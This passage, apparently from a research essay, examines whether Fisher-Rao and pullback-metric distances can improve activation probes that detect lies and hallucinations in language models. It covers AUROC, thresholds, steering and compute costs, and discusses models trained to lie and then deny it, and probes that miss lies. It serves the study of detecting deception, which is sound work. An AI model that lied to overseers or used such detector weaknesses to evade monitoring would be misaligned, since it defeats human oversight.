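Both toy models are inferences about what could happen, but some measurements suggest that directions with little effect on the output do carry information about errors. In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network to detect wrong answers from only the 256 directions that contribute least to the logits, roughly 5 percent of the total. On two question sets and two models, the AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.89, compared with 0.60 to 0.76 for directions chosen at random from the full set.

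This is evidence about hallucinations, not lies. Unlike the training questions, the test questions included some that the model had never answered correctly in ten attempts, so the detector may partly have recognized unfamiliar questions.

A direction nearly orthogonal to the output vectors can also affect the output indirectly. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found features in such directions that influence how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens. This may happen through the final normalization. If the model divides an activation by its length, a larger component in such a direction shrinks every logit. The pullback metric would include this effect, so the directions that Hu and colleagues used may be longer in that metric than their analysis of the output vectors suggests.

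Directions that are short under the metric can still matter, because the metric describes small steps and lies may differ from honest replies by large ones. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, estimated the 128 directions at a middle layer to which predictions were most sensitive. Deleting all 128 from Mistral-7B's activations changed its predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.06. Keeping only those 128 ruined the predictions, with divergences of 5 to 10 across the larger models. The other directions therefore carried most of the information needed for the predictions. The pattern was reversed in GPT-2 models, and Bell had only 200 texts for the larger models, too few for a stable estimate of the directions.

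### Measuring later text or a follow-up answer

Defenders of the metric could reply that it should measure the whole continuation, not just the next token, because the model's record of the truth may affect what it writes later, when a user asks for details. The KL divergence for a whole continuation is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so a record that affects any later token has a positive length.

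Computing this is much harder. With Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁴ possible ten-token continuations, so a researcher would have to estimate the metric from samples. If the model's later text is consistent with what it said earlier, that text may show no difference either.

It takes less computation to ask a question and measure only the answer. Cooney and colleagues do something similar with a linear probe. They ask the model whether it lied in its last message and train the probe on the activation at the "yes" or "no". In the training data, the model is instructed to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. According to Von Klinski and colleagues, the hypothesis behind the method is that lies become more salient in the activations when a model has to evaluate what it has just said.

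An information-geometric distance computed from the model's answer about whether it lied would miss much of what a probe on its activations can use. Reading the answer is enough to catch a model that admits lying, but a model that denies it gives the same answer as an honest model, so only the activations can reveal the difference.

Small differences in the answer's probability could still help detect lies, but measuring them with Fisher-Rao distance cannot improve the ranking of replies. Suppose an honest model says "yes" with probability 0.02 and a lying one with probability 0.05. The Fisher-Rao distance between these probabilities is 0.167, almost three times the distance between 0.50 and 0.53. The ranking stays the same because a higher probability of "yes" still means a higher score.

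### Rescaling a score does not change its AUROC

The same limit applies to any single score. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and a strictly increasing function never changes that order, so such a conversion cannot improve AUROC. The scores 2.1 and −0.4 from the first Paris example correspond to probabilities of 0.89 and 0.40. Converting these to positions in the Fisher-Rao metric with 2 arcsin √p gives 2.47 and 1.37, so the true statement still ranks above the false one.

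A new distance can help only if it changes the direction the probe learns, how examples are grouped, or the alarm threshold. The proposed penalty wᵀG⁻¹w would change the direction. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, a new distance would change the grouping by giving each activation different neighbours. With Euclidean distance, however, Cho and colleagues found no advantage for nearest neighbours over linear probes on correct and incorrect answers.

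Changing the distance can move the threshold for flagging a lie even when the ranking of replies stays the same. Suppose a typical honest reply has a logit of −1 and a typical lie has a logit of 5. If a detector assigns each reply to the nearer of the two, its threshold is 2 with Euclidean distance and 0.96 with Fisher-Rao distance, so it flags a reply at 1.5 only with Fisher-Rao distance. This could matter in practice, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.936 caught none of the 139 lies in one Liars' Bench dataset at the benchmark's threshold. But researchers can also move the threshold without changing the distance. Al Zami and colleagues, for example, choose thresholds that flag 1, 5 or 10 percent of the honest answers in each dataset.

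When examples come from several settings, adjusting the scores within each setting can improve the combined AUROC. Suppose honest replies score 0 and lies 1 in one setting, while honest replies score 5 and lies 6 in another. The combined AUROC is 0.75, because lies in the first setting score below honest replies in the second. Subtracting the average honest score in each setting raises it to 1. Yeats and colleagues observed that their geometric scores for hallucinations vary between subjects in this way. A metric that changes from point to point might make the adjustment automatically, but there is no evidence that the Fisher metric does so for lies.

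### Better steering is not better detection

The measured gains from information geometry come from steering, where the aim is to change one behaviour while disturbing others as little as possible. The metric suits this task because it measures that disturbance. A lie detector doesn't change the model's output, so it has no such side effects to reduce.

Park and colleagues' dual steering method does not change the weights of its linear probe, so the probe's AUROC on unaltered activations stays the same.

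Better control of a model need not bring better detection, as Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) show in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2-2B about real and invented places, people and events. A linear probe distinguished the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding the difference of means to the activations made the model invent more answers. The direction that did make the model refuse to answer distinguished the questions only weakly.

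A Fisher length measures how much a prediction changes, but not whether it becomes more or less accurate. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026), the ordinary gradient accurately predicted how small changes to activations affected the error on the correct token. The Fisher term alone predicted this much less accurately.

### What each method costs

A linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation needs 4,096 multiplications and a sum. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, puts the time for this step at under half a millisecond, far less than running the model. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, comparing all layers on 5,000 examples and training the final five probes took only about 35 seconds on one graphics processor.

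Comparing two next-token predictions also takes little compute, since it requires only one sum over the vocabulary. But the objection about lies applies most strongly to this version, because it uses only the output.

The pullback metric takes more computation. For 4,096-dimensional activations, G has almost 17 million entries, and they change from one activation to the next. Researchers can avoid writing out the whole matrix by computing its product with one vector at a time, which takes a forward and a backward calculation through the later layers. Measuring a 20-step path from one activation to each of 1,000 reference activations would take 20,000 such products, and searching for the shortest paths would take more. Steering needs G⁻¹, which takes repeated products. Picozzi proves that, for a fixed accuracy and a fixed relative size of the term added to G, the number of repetitions need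 not grow with the width of the model.

Using the final layer's metric H at earlier layers takes less computation than using the pullback metric, which accounts for the layers in between. Wang and colleagues compared the two for steering. For the same change in verb form, steering with H disturbed other predictions 1.35 to 2.72 times as much as steering with the pullback metric on GPT-2 Small, and 1.41 to 3.56 times as much on Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B the ratios were 0.98 to 1.33, based on only 5 to 18 cases per layer. The extra computation is therefore often worthwhile for steering.

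For detection, a researcher could instead average G over many texts in advance and use the average in the penalty wᵀG⁻¹w. Training would take more compute, but the finished detector would still be a linear probe that needs one weighted sum per activation. The averaged metric would be the same everywhere, so the space would be flat.
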